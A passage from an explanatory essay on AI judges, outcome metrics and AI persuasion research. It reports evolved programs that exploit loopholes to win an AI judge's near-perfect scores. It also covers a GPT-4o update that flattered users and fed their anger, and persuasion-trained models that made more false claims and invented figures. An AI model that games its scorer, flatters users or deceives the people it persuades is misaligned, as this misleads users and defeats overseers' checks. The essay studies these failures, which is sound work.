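These defences concern training, where a judge's average error matters. A search instead uses the judge to pick out the rare attempt that succeeds. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, and a judge passes 95% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it would pass 95 good ones and 999 bad ones, so only about 9% of those it passes would be good.

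| Check | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Share of passes that are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two judges, where the second also passes half of the first one's mistakes | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Two judges with identical errors | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Exact verifier | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A second judge helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but hardly at all if both misjudge the same answers. AlphaProof guesses an answer hundreds of times and tries to prove each guess, so a judge that accepted 1% of false statements would have ruined its method.

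The result also depends on the share of candidates that are good. If 1 in 10 is good, 91% of those the single judge passes are good. AI judges are therefore much more useful for choosing among a competent writer's drafts than for finding a breakthrough among many failures.

In practice, two language models probably share many errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, weak and strong judges made a nearly identical mix of mistakes, which suggests this, although two judges can make the same kind of mistake on different answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of five judges and found that the choice of judge alone greatly affected the results. Averaging several judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. The researchers did better than with any single judge by giving more weight to more confident judges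 and leaving out of training the answers on which the judges disagreed most. Discarding disputed answers is close to requiring two passes in the table, and it works only where the judges' errors differ enough to make them disagree.

The table also assumes a fixed error rate, but a search that learns from the judge's verdicts will produce more candidates of the kind the judge wrongly accepts. If the share of bad candidates that the judge passes rises from 1% to 5%, only 2% of the candidates it passes are good.

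### Evolutionary search scored by a judge

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolution without an Oracle* that replacing AlphaEvolve's evaluator with an AI judge works. In their system, MADE, a language model splits an instruction into small requirements that a judge can check with a yes or no, such as whether a chart has a title. One model writes four solutions. A stronger model marks each requirement and explains what is missing, and the model that wrote the solutions uses these explanations to revise the better half. The cycle runs three times.

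On a set of software projects, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, against 39.9% for the best rival system. Its first batch, before any evolution, already met 48.5%, so the search added 13 points. Only 1.8% of projects worked from start to finish after evolution, compared with 3.6% before it and 5.5% for the rival. Those percentages match one, two and three projects out of 55, too few to rank the systems, but meeting more requirements did not produce more finished software.

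In two of the other three tests, the judge that guided the search also gave the final scores. The average on a test of general abilities rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but a search that had learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would show the same rise. The chart-drawing test is somewhat more convincing because the judge compared each chart with a reference picture. The score rose from 46.2 to 59.9, but only to 54.3 when the judge gave scores without explanations.

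Brown, He and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from their judge in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to look for bijections, rules that pair each object in one set with exactly one object in another. A program measured how close each candidate came to a true pairing. An AI judge scored what the program could not measure, including whether the rule was simple and revealed something about the structure of the two sets. When the same model scored the same candidate program repeatedly, the scores covered the entire possible range.

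The team could not find a good weight for such a judge. When the weight was too low, the judge failed to penalize useless solutions, and when it was too high, programs that had received a lucky score took over the search. The system solved one of three problems, and mathematicians already knew a solution to that one. It also found loopholes, such as programs that listed every object in both sets and paired them off in order. After the judge was instructed to give these programs zero, a program for another problem searched by brute force for a partner with the right property. It earned a near-perfect score, though a mathematician would reject it at once.

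The two papers probably differ because they asked their judges different questions. "Does the chart have a title?" has an answer in a sense that "Is this rule intuitive?" does not, and when Zhao and colleagues had their judge re-mark the same charts, its marks were highly consistent. Splitting a judgment into many small ones also averages out random errors, though not errors that all lean the same way. If a judge gets each of ten yes-or-no questions wrong 10% of the time at random, the average is typically off by about 9 points in 100 (one standard deviation), compared with 30 for a single question.

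Brown and colleagues recommend using AI judges as filters, for example to reject programs that cheat, and leaving the scoring to ordinary code. This makes sense when good candidates are rare, because a filter whose errors are unrelated to those of another check can remove many of the bad candidates that check lets through.

A language model can also write a checking program once and use it for all the scoring, which makes the scores repeatable. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VeriEvolve* on 30 tasks that involve creating and rearranging files. A model read each task, invented examples of right and wrong outcomes, and wrote a program to tell them apart. The program then stayed fixed while other models evolved a better way of doing the task. A weaker agent went from 6 solved tasks to 18, and a stronger one from 27 to 30. The team did not compare this with giving the agents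 the same number of extra attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone.

Each task in the benchmark came with a checking program that had taken experts several hours to write, and Li and colleagues used these programs as the final authority. The weaker agent's solutions to 21 tasks passed the AI-written checkers, but three of them were wrong. In one case the task required a placeholder in eight empty folders, but the checker looked in only five. Once the trusted program had revealed such a gap, the system repaired its own checker by comparing the wrong result with a correct one. Without the trusted program, the best available warning was a difference between the weaker and stronger agents' results, which would have caught all three errors but also raised a false alarm on 10 of the 18 correct solutions.

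Li and colleagues also used the trusted check to select which AI-written checkers entered the study. On database tasks, 15 of 21 qualified. They call removing this dependence on a trusted check the main remaining step. For now, their results show that an AI-written evaluator can direct a search between occasional checks by something more reliable. This takes fewer trusted scores than scoring every attempt, but it still requires a trusted check.

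### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics is a good place to test judges because a formal checker, a person or a language model can judge the same argument. Human markers graded the proofs that earned Gemini a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so a system can write correct, difficult proofs without a formal checker. The result provides little evidence about AI judges, because people did the final marking and Olympiad markers know the problems and their solutions beforehand.

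Research problems in mathematics have no marking scheme. Brown and colleagues also asked OpenEvolve for a "combinatorial interpretation", a family of objects whose number matches a given formula. Code could confirm the count, but many of the candidate programs had long, elaborate definitions that looked promising and turned out to be meaningless when somebody tried to construct an example. The AI judge could not reliably pick out the good candidates, and the mathematicians also found the programs hard to evaluate.

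In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warns that the results without one could contain errors. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader needs to check only that the formal statement matches the claim; otherwise somebody has to read the argument. A single referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly 14 years to get through all 722.

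An AI judge could shorten the queue of proofs waiting to be checked, but the share of approved proofs that are correct depends on how often the model's proofs are right. A judge that passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones approves a set that is nearly 99% correct if 9 in 10 of the model's proofs are correct, but only about 9% correct if 1 in 100 are. Finding out which case applies requires checking a sample of the proofs with a method more reliable than the judge.

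## Advertising and engagement metrics

An AI judge predicts whether an answer will work. When trying an answer is easy, a system can instead try it and measure what happens. David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, propose this as the next basis for AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that systems like AlphaZero did not move beyond simulations with exactly defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems. Language models became far more general by learning from human text and ratings. Silver and Sutton argue that ratings also limit performance, because a system cannot discover a strategy whose value its raters don't recognize.

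Silver and Sutton would replace ratings with what they call grounded rewards, signals from the environment. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Silver has since acted on his views. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was leaving Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

Silver and Sutton list sales, visits and likes among the possible signals. Researchers have trained systems on such outcome metrics from websites since at least 2010, at a scale no other field matches, so their results are a good test of the proposal.

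### Choosing among adverts

A website with several adverts has to find out from its own visitors which one works best. It loses clicks when it shows a weak advert to learn about it, and when it settles too early on one that did well by chance. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. As in poker, the aim is to keep regret low, which here means the clicks lost by not always showing the best advert.

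A common solution, Thompson sampling, shows each advert in proportion to the probability that it is the best. Suppose advert A has had 20 clicks from 1,000 showings and advert B has had 1 click from 100. B's observed click rate is half of A's, but 100 showings is little evidence. If the algorithm starts by treating all click rates as equally likely, B still has nearly a 40% chance of being better, so it gets nearly 40% of the next visitors. If B then reaches 10 clicks from 1,000 showings, its chance of being better falls to about 4%, and so does its share of visitors.

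A contextual bandit also uses what the site knows about each visitor. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) tested one such algorithm, LinUCB, on logged data from Yahoo's front page, where the task was to choose which news story to highlight for each visitor. LinUCB picks the article with the highest value of

xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

x is a list of numbers describing the visitor and the article, and θ holds the learned weights, so the first term is the predicted click rate. The second term, scaled by α, is larger when the algorithm has seen few similar cases, as recorded in A. AlphaZero's search adds a similar bonus to moves it has rarely tried.

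A bandit problem is much easier than chess because each decision is a single action and the reward arrives within seconds or minutes. It also needs no simulator. A site cannot return a visitor to an earlier state to try a different action, but a million visitors provide a million nearly independent trials. This supply of trials, which generals and chief executives lack, is the main reason advertising suits learning from real outcomes.

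### Learning from old choices

A site that has run for years has a log of which adverts it showed and who clicked. Comparing click rates in the log can mislead, because an advert that the old system showed mostly to keen shoppers will look better than it is.

The standard correction is importance weighting. The log has to include the probability p with which the old system chose each advert a for each visitor x. If a new policy π would choose the same advert with probability π(a|x), its click rate over n logged visits is estimated by

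(1/n) × Σ click × π(a|x) / p(a|x)

A site can estimate the click rate of a new policy without trying it on any visitors. It gives each click more weight if the new policy would show that advert more often than the old one did. Suppose the old system chose at random, showing advert B 10% of the time and advert A otherwise. It showed A to 9,000 visitors, who clicked 90 times, and B to 1,000 visitors, who clicked 20 times. If the new policy would show B 80% of the time, each click on B counts 8 times and each click on A counts about 0.22 times. This gives 180 weighted clicks in 10,000 visits, or an estimated click rate of 1.8%.

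The estimate is noisy, however, because 160 of the 180 weighted clicks come from 20 real ones. Its typical error is about 0.36 percentage points, a fifth of the estimate. If the old system had never shown B, the log would contain no information about it. A learned world model has the same problem with situations missing from its recordings, which cannot include adverts that nobody has written yet.

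The method is useful within these limits. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues used causal inference to predict the effects of changes to the advert placement system of Microsoft's Bing search engine. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) similarly compared algorithms on recorded visits and clicks from Yahoo's front page.

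### What one test costs

Companies run randomised tests, also called A/B tests, to find out whether a change helped. They assign people at random to the new or old version, then compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the change.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the present rate of the outcome and δ is the smallest change the test should detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and it should detect a real change of size δ 80% of the time. To detect a rise in purchases from 1.00% to 1.05%, n is 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005², or about 630,000 people in each group. The table shows the cost for other rises from 1.00%. It assumes that each visitor or impression (one showing of one item to one person)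 counts once and belongs to a single test.

| New purchase rate | People in each group | Time for a shop with 10,000 visitors a day | Tests a day with a billion impressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.50% | 6,300 | Just over a day | 79,000 |
| 1.10% | 158,000 | One month | 3,200 |
| 1.05% | 634,000 | Four months | 790 |
| 1.01% | 15.8 million | Nearly nine years | 32 |

AlphaEvolve needed thousands of attempts for a typical problem, and FunSearch needed millions. At 790 tests a day, a platform could score 5,000 attempts in about a week, but a million would take three and a half years. The shop could score three attempts a year. The same search method is therefore practical for a very large company but useless for a small one, even though both can measure what they want equally accurately.

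Real tests need more data than the formula suggests because people who return on the second day add less information than new people would. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) therefore treats the length of a test and the number of people in it as separate choices.

Randomised tests can also be wrong. If a platform ran 790 tests a day on changes that did nothing, about 20 a day would look like improvements. But errors in a second test on new people are independent of errors in the first, so repeating those 20 tests would leave about one false success every two days. A second AI judge is not guaranteed to reduce errors in this way, because it may misjudge the same answers as the first.

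### Systems that write the adverts

Bandit algorithms choose among existing adverts. Language models can now write new ones, which makes finding a good advert a search-plus-learning problem, with the public's response as the verifier.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained a reward model on past cases where advertisers had run several texts with the same image, title and audience, so that differences in clicks reflected the wording. Then they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write texts that scored well, with penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model.

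The researchers tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers over ten weeks in 2024. Each advertiser received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate good adverts. The AdLlama group's click rate was 6.7% higher, at roughly 3.3% against 3.1%, though the data fit any true gain from under 1% to about 13%. The study comes from Meta, but random assignment makes it far better evidence than a comparison of customers who chose a tool with those who didn't.

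AdLlama learned from clicks because purchases were too rare. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 5% relative rise takes about 200,000 people in each group when 3.1% click, but about 6.4 million when 0.1% buy. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model in only one round, on old data. It got no feedback on its own adverts, so it could not try styles missing from the records.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) added a live experiment. In this system, also in use at Meta, a language model writes five variations on a human-written advert, and a model trained on past A/B tests ranks them. The language model uses the ranking to identify what the better variations have in common, then writes five more. The system repeats this many times in parallel. People review the top results, and a bandit algorithm tests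 the approved adverts on real users.

The largest trial sent 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by AI, to 5.1 million recipients. Recipients opened the best AI version 45.1% more often than the best human one. The best AI version also led by 46.7% in a trial with push notifications and by 36.2% in a second email trial.

These figures compare the best of many AI versions with the best of a few human ones. The AI wrote all six of the most successful emails, but it also wrote 40 of the 50 versions, so this would happen about one time in four even if the AI and the people wrote equally well. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human version, so a typical AI email was no better than a typical human one. The gain seems to have come from producing many varied attempts cheaply and reliably finding the exceptional ones.

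The ranking model could not have found the best emails alone. The email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and the winner was 19th on its list. None of its top ten beat the best human email, though its top 30 included five of the six that did. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model should only be used to select candidates for a live test, and that it should select many.

Repeated rewriting also led to the over-optimisation familiar from reward models. A second ranking model, trained on different experiments, scored the rewritten adverts. One round of rewriting raised the average score by 0.355, enough to win about 59% of comparisons with the first drafts. The gain was only 0.221 after two rounds and 0.160 after three, so the deployed system rewrites only once.

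In a simulation of 100,000 messages based on the email results, splitting traffic equally among the versions was as likely to find a winner as Thompson sampling, a bandit method. But the equal split lost nearly three times as many opens during the test.

Other field evidence is mixed:

- **Choosing images.** *Creative4U* (2025) describes a month-long test on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Images chosen by a language model that can read pictures got 2.4% more clicks than images chosen by a bandit, and raised the conversion rate (the share of people who go on to buy) by 0.96%.
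- **Teams on X.** In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), adverts by teams of one person and one AI got about as many clicks as adverts by two people, over 4.9 million impressions. A language model had rated the human–AI adverts higher for their text and likely clicks. With only 7,546 clicks in total, the test would probably have missed a difference much smaller than 7%.
- **AI images on news sites.** AdNews' *Study* (2026) covers research that the advertising company Taboola commissioned. In the raw data, AI adverts had a click rate of 0.76% against 0.65% for human ones, but under the strictest statistical controls the two did about equally well. Without random assignment, the raw lead would have looked like a 17% improvement.

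Random assignment by the researcher may not isolate an advert's effect if the platform then decides who sees it. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which tested 2,000 adverts in 400 campaigns, could not separate the effect of an advert from that of the platform's delivery algorithm. An advert may do well because its wording is better or because the algorithm showed it to a more receptive audience. This matters to a researcher who wants to know which words persuade people, though it may not matter to an advertiser who will use the same platform again.

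Lee and colleagues list settings where their method may fail, including small advertisers, heavily regulated content and goals that take a long time to show results. Their trials measured opens and similar engagement, not sales.

### Clicks and satisfaction

Even when measured perfectly, a click is a proxy for what a platform wants. A platform may want to keep people entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general to decide which post to show one user at one moment. Platforms therefore predict behavior they can count. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

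Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants answered questions about all the tweets, in mixed order and without seeing which set each came from. The table gives the algorithm's effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

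| Answers about the tweets | Algorithm compared with latest tweets |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users only slightly preferred its choices to a plain list of recent tweets, and for political tweets they preferred the plain list. The algorithm also made people feel more of every emotion the survey measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because unhappy users might leave.

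Milli and colleagues then sorted about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed contained less anger and partisanship, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, at least for anyone who hopes that a feed will make people less hostile to each other. They are also harder to collect, because platforms record every click automatically but seldom get answers to a survey.

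The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered one moment on one platform, but more recent work supports its main point. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, and called engagement at best an indirect proxy for such values.

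### What a short test misses

A two-week test misses any effects that appear later. A shop that emails its customers twice as often may sell more this month but find next year that half of them have unsubscribed. The shop could run the test for a year, but it would then get only one result a year, and its products and customers would have changed in the meantime. Silver and Sutton want systems that pursue goals over months or years, and they acknowledge that the time real actions take may act as a natural brake on AI's progress.

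The formula for sample size also assumes that what happens to one person doesn't affect another. Suppose a ticket site shows half of its visitors a "selling fast" notice for a concert that will sell all 1,000 seats anyway. The visitors who see the notice hurry and buy 600, leaving 400 for the rest. The test shows a 50% lift, but if the site shows the notice to everybody, it still sells 1,000 seats. This problem is common where people compete for the same goods or advertisers share a fixed budget.

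On social media, ranking algorithms can influence users by changing what people write. If the ranking rewards angry posts, users may learn to write more of them, and these posts also reach users in an experiment's comparison group. The two groups then look alike even though the ranking has changed the whole platform. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. It could not measure this indirect effect, so whether the algorithms affect polarisation in the long run remains an open question.

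Companies can reduce interactions between test groups by assigning everyone in a town or country to the same version. But a test with 400 towns has 400 independent units instead of millions of people, so it may no longer detect a 5% change.

### An update that flattered

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

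The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and that the new signal, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Changes to the use of memory and fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

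OpenAI's usual automated evaluations looked good before release, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for flattery. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

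Silver and Sutton propose a safeguard against bad metrics. A network would combine measured signals into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would gradually correct that combination. In OpenAI's case, user satisfaction was probably part of the problem. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that a thumbs-up is the wrong kind of satisfaction. They distinguish between an expert who judges a cake recipe in advance and a person who reports whether the cake tasted good. Someone who rates advice a few seconds after reading it is like the expert, judging it before seeing the results. A rating given a month later, after the user had followed the advice, would be closer to what they propose, but few users would provide one, and other events during that month could also affect the rating.

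The episode also supports their claim that people can correct a bad reward through trial and error, since OpenAI noticed the fault within days of the full release. The correction depended on people recognising behaviour that the metrics had not captured, and it came after the update had reached the public. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release based on its testers' qualitative judgments, even when the A/B tests look good.

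## Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, which gives a system an outcome metric to learn from. Sceptics often name persuasion as a task without a verifier, because no program can certify that an argument will change somebody's mind. Persuasion is therefore a fairly direct test of their argument that search-plus-learning systems depend on automatic verifiers.

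### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchange text messages with a persuader for about ten minutes, and rate their agreement again. Researchers assign some people at random to a control group, whose members have no persuasive conversation. The measure is

persuasive effect = average final rating of the persuaded group − average final rating of the control group

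If both groups start at 45, and the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 47, the effect is 11 points. Without the control group, the 2-point drift from answering the same question twice would count as persuasion.

Some experiments also record actions, such as signing a petition or donating money. Both kinds of score arrive within minutes and can come from thousands of people, but they are noisy, and a persuader can't take back a reply and try another on the same person.

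### A reward learned from real conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

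Each model received one of eight prompts. The most persuasive, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the researchers expected a model to gain from a hundred times as much training compute.

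The team then used the ratings from 56,283 of the conversations to train a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how far the person's opinion would move. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest prediction.

The result is a small search-plus-learning system. Like AlphaZero's value estimate, the reward model predicts the final result from the present situation. The search looks only one reply ahead and does not predict the person's answer, so it needs no simulator. The system needs no exact verifier either, because the reward model learned from people's measured responses. The researchers then tested the method on new, randomly assigned participants.

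Using a reward model to choose replies added 2.3 points on average to the persuasive effect of open models that had received only general chat training. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, so the reward model accounted for about a third of the final effect. This made Llama as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, or slightly more so. On models that commercial developers had already trained heavily, there was no gain in the second experiment and a gain of 0.8 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.6. The researchers suspect that these models write replies that are too alike for the choice to matter much. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations gave no significant gain.

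Choosing the best of 12 replies is also mild optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that quality falls when a search optimises much more strongly against a reward model, and this experiment can't show at what point that would happen with persuasion.

At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations total about 8,400 hours. Paying people £12 an hour for that time would cost roughly £100,000, which a political party could afford. But nobody can speed up a conversation with a person the way AlphaZero's designers sped up games of chess.

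### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used language models to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web. On a sample, the automatic accuracy scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The models' persuasiveness depended heavily on how many claims they made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Of all claims, 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was prompted for facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points, and nearly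 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of training for persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The reward favoured making many claims, and accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The designers wanted persuasion and got it, so this isn't quite reward hacking, but nothing in the reward protected accuracy. A trainer could add an automatic fact-checker to the reward, though the effect on persuasiveness is unknown.

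### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June and since revised. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, human and AI persuaders argued for the same ten UK policies, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI systems were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best in 2025.

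| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | £30 an hour, about eight hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
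| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament performers and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with AI's. With about 1,000 conversations for each group, the margin of error on AI's lead was about plus or minus 1.5 points. After adjusting for luck, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

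Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their deficit, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect matched that of the coached debaters. So the AI's lead came mostly from how much it could write, whereas AlphaZero's superiority at chess comes from choosing better moves. This difference may not matter to a campaign, which would have no need to slow the AI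 down.

The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

No reward model chose the AI persuaders' replies in this study. The researchers had used real people's responses to help choose the prompts, but the models' skill came from their general training. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI can persuade without a verifier than that search improves its persuasion.

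### Opinions and actions

An attitude rating is still a proxy if the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested how good a proxy it is in a study of 14,779 people in the UK. AI models tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

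In the second of two experiments, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The fact-heavy prompt changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine several techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

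The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment. These are too few data points to rule out a moderate relationship, but a system that learned only from opinion ratings, as the 2025 reward model did, could learn arguments poorly suited to getting supporters to act. It could learn from signatures instead, but the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points, so a search among such strategies might gain little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to start a conversation.

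### Simulated audiences

Using language models as the audience during training avoids the need to pay people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used this method with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people from written biographies, and each simulated person chose between two versions of each message. Training then made the models more likely to write the versions that the majority chose.

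The table shows results for a variant of this method in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. An untrained model would win 50% of comparisons with itself, so the gain is the win rate minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether messages contained each fault.

| Task and model | Gain with simulated audience | Fault | Share of messages before | Share after |
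| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Adds numbers missing from the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Uses populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Adds numbers missing from the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Adds numbers missing from the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

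One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The increase in invented numbers in Qwen's posts was large and consistent across repeated gradings. The evidence from sales pitches is much weaker. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained copies of Llama. The 14% increase is also only about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, which is smaller than the variation between GPT-4o's repeated gradings of the untrained model.

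El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in persuasion remained. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but invented numbers in the election speeches no longer increased on average.

The only test with real people used sales pitches from one trained Llama model. Participants preferred its pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which almost exactly matches the simulated result. Only 38 people made these choices, about 24 each, so the evidence is weaker than 925 independent answers would be. They said which description would make them more likely to buy, but did not buy anything. Suh and colleagues found that people saw no improvement in a writing assistant trained against a role-playing simulator. Success with short pitches may therefore not extend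 to longer conversations.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar transfer between simulated listeners. A model with 3 billion parameters that learned to persuade a Llama model also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models. This suggests that it learned more than the quirks of the Llama model. But the listeners were all language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have.

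According to *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), people resist persuasion for different reasons, such as a settled belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure or ambivalence. Each reason calls for a different approach, but most simulated listeners ignore the differences. A persuader trained on listeners who give way easily won't learn how to persuade people who resist.

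### One conversation and a campaign

The effects of a single conversation fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the comparison with experts, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

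A campaign would talk to people repeatedly, and nobody yet knows how the effects of those conversations would combine. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 12 points and 40% of any shift survives each month. If the effects of monthly conversations add together, the shift is about 20 points just after the sixth. If each conversation only restores what has faded, the shift is still 12 points, and if people get tired of the subject, it is less. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that could help answer such questions. Its participants discussed one topic with an AI model over four weeks.

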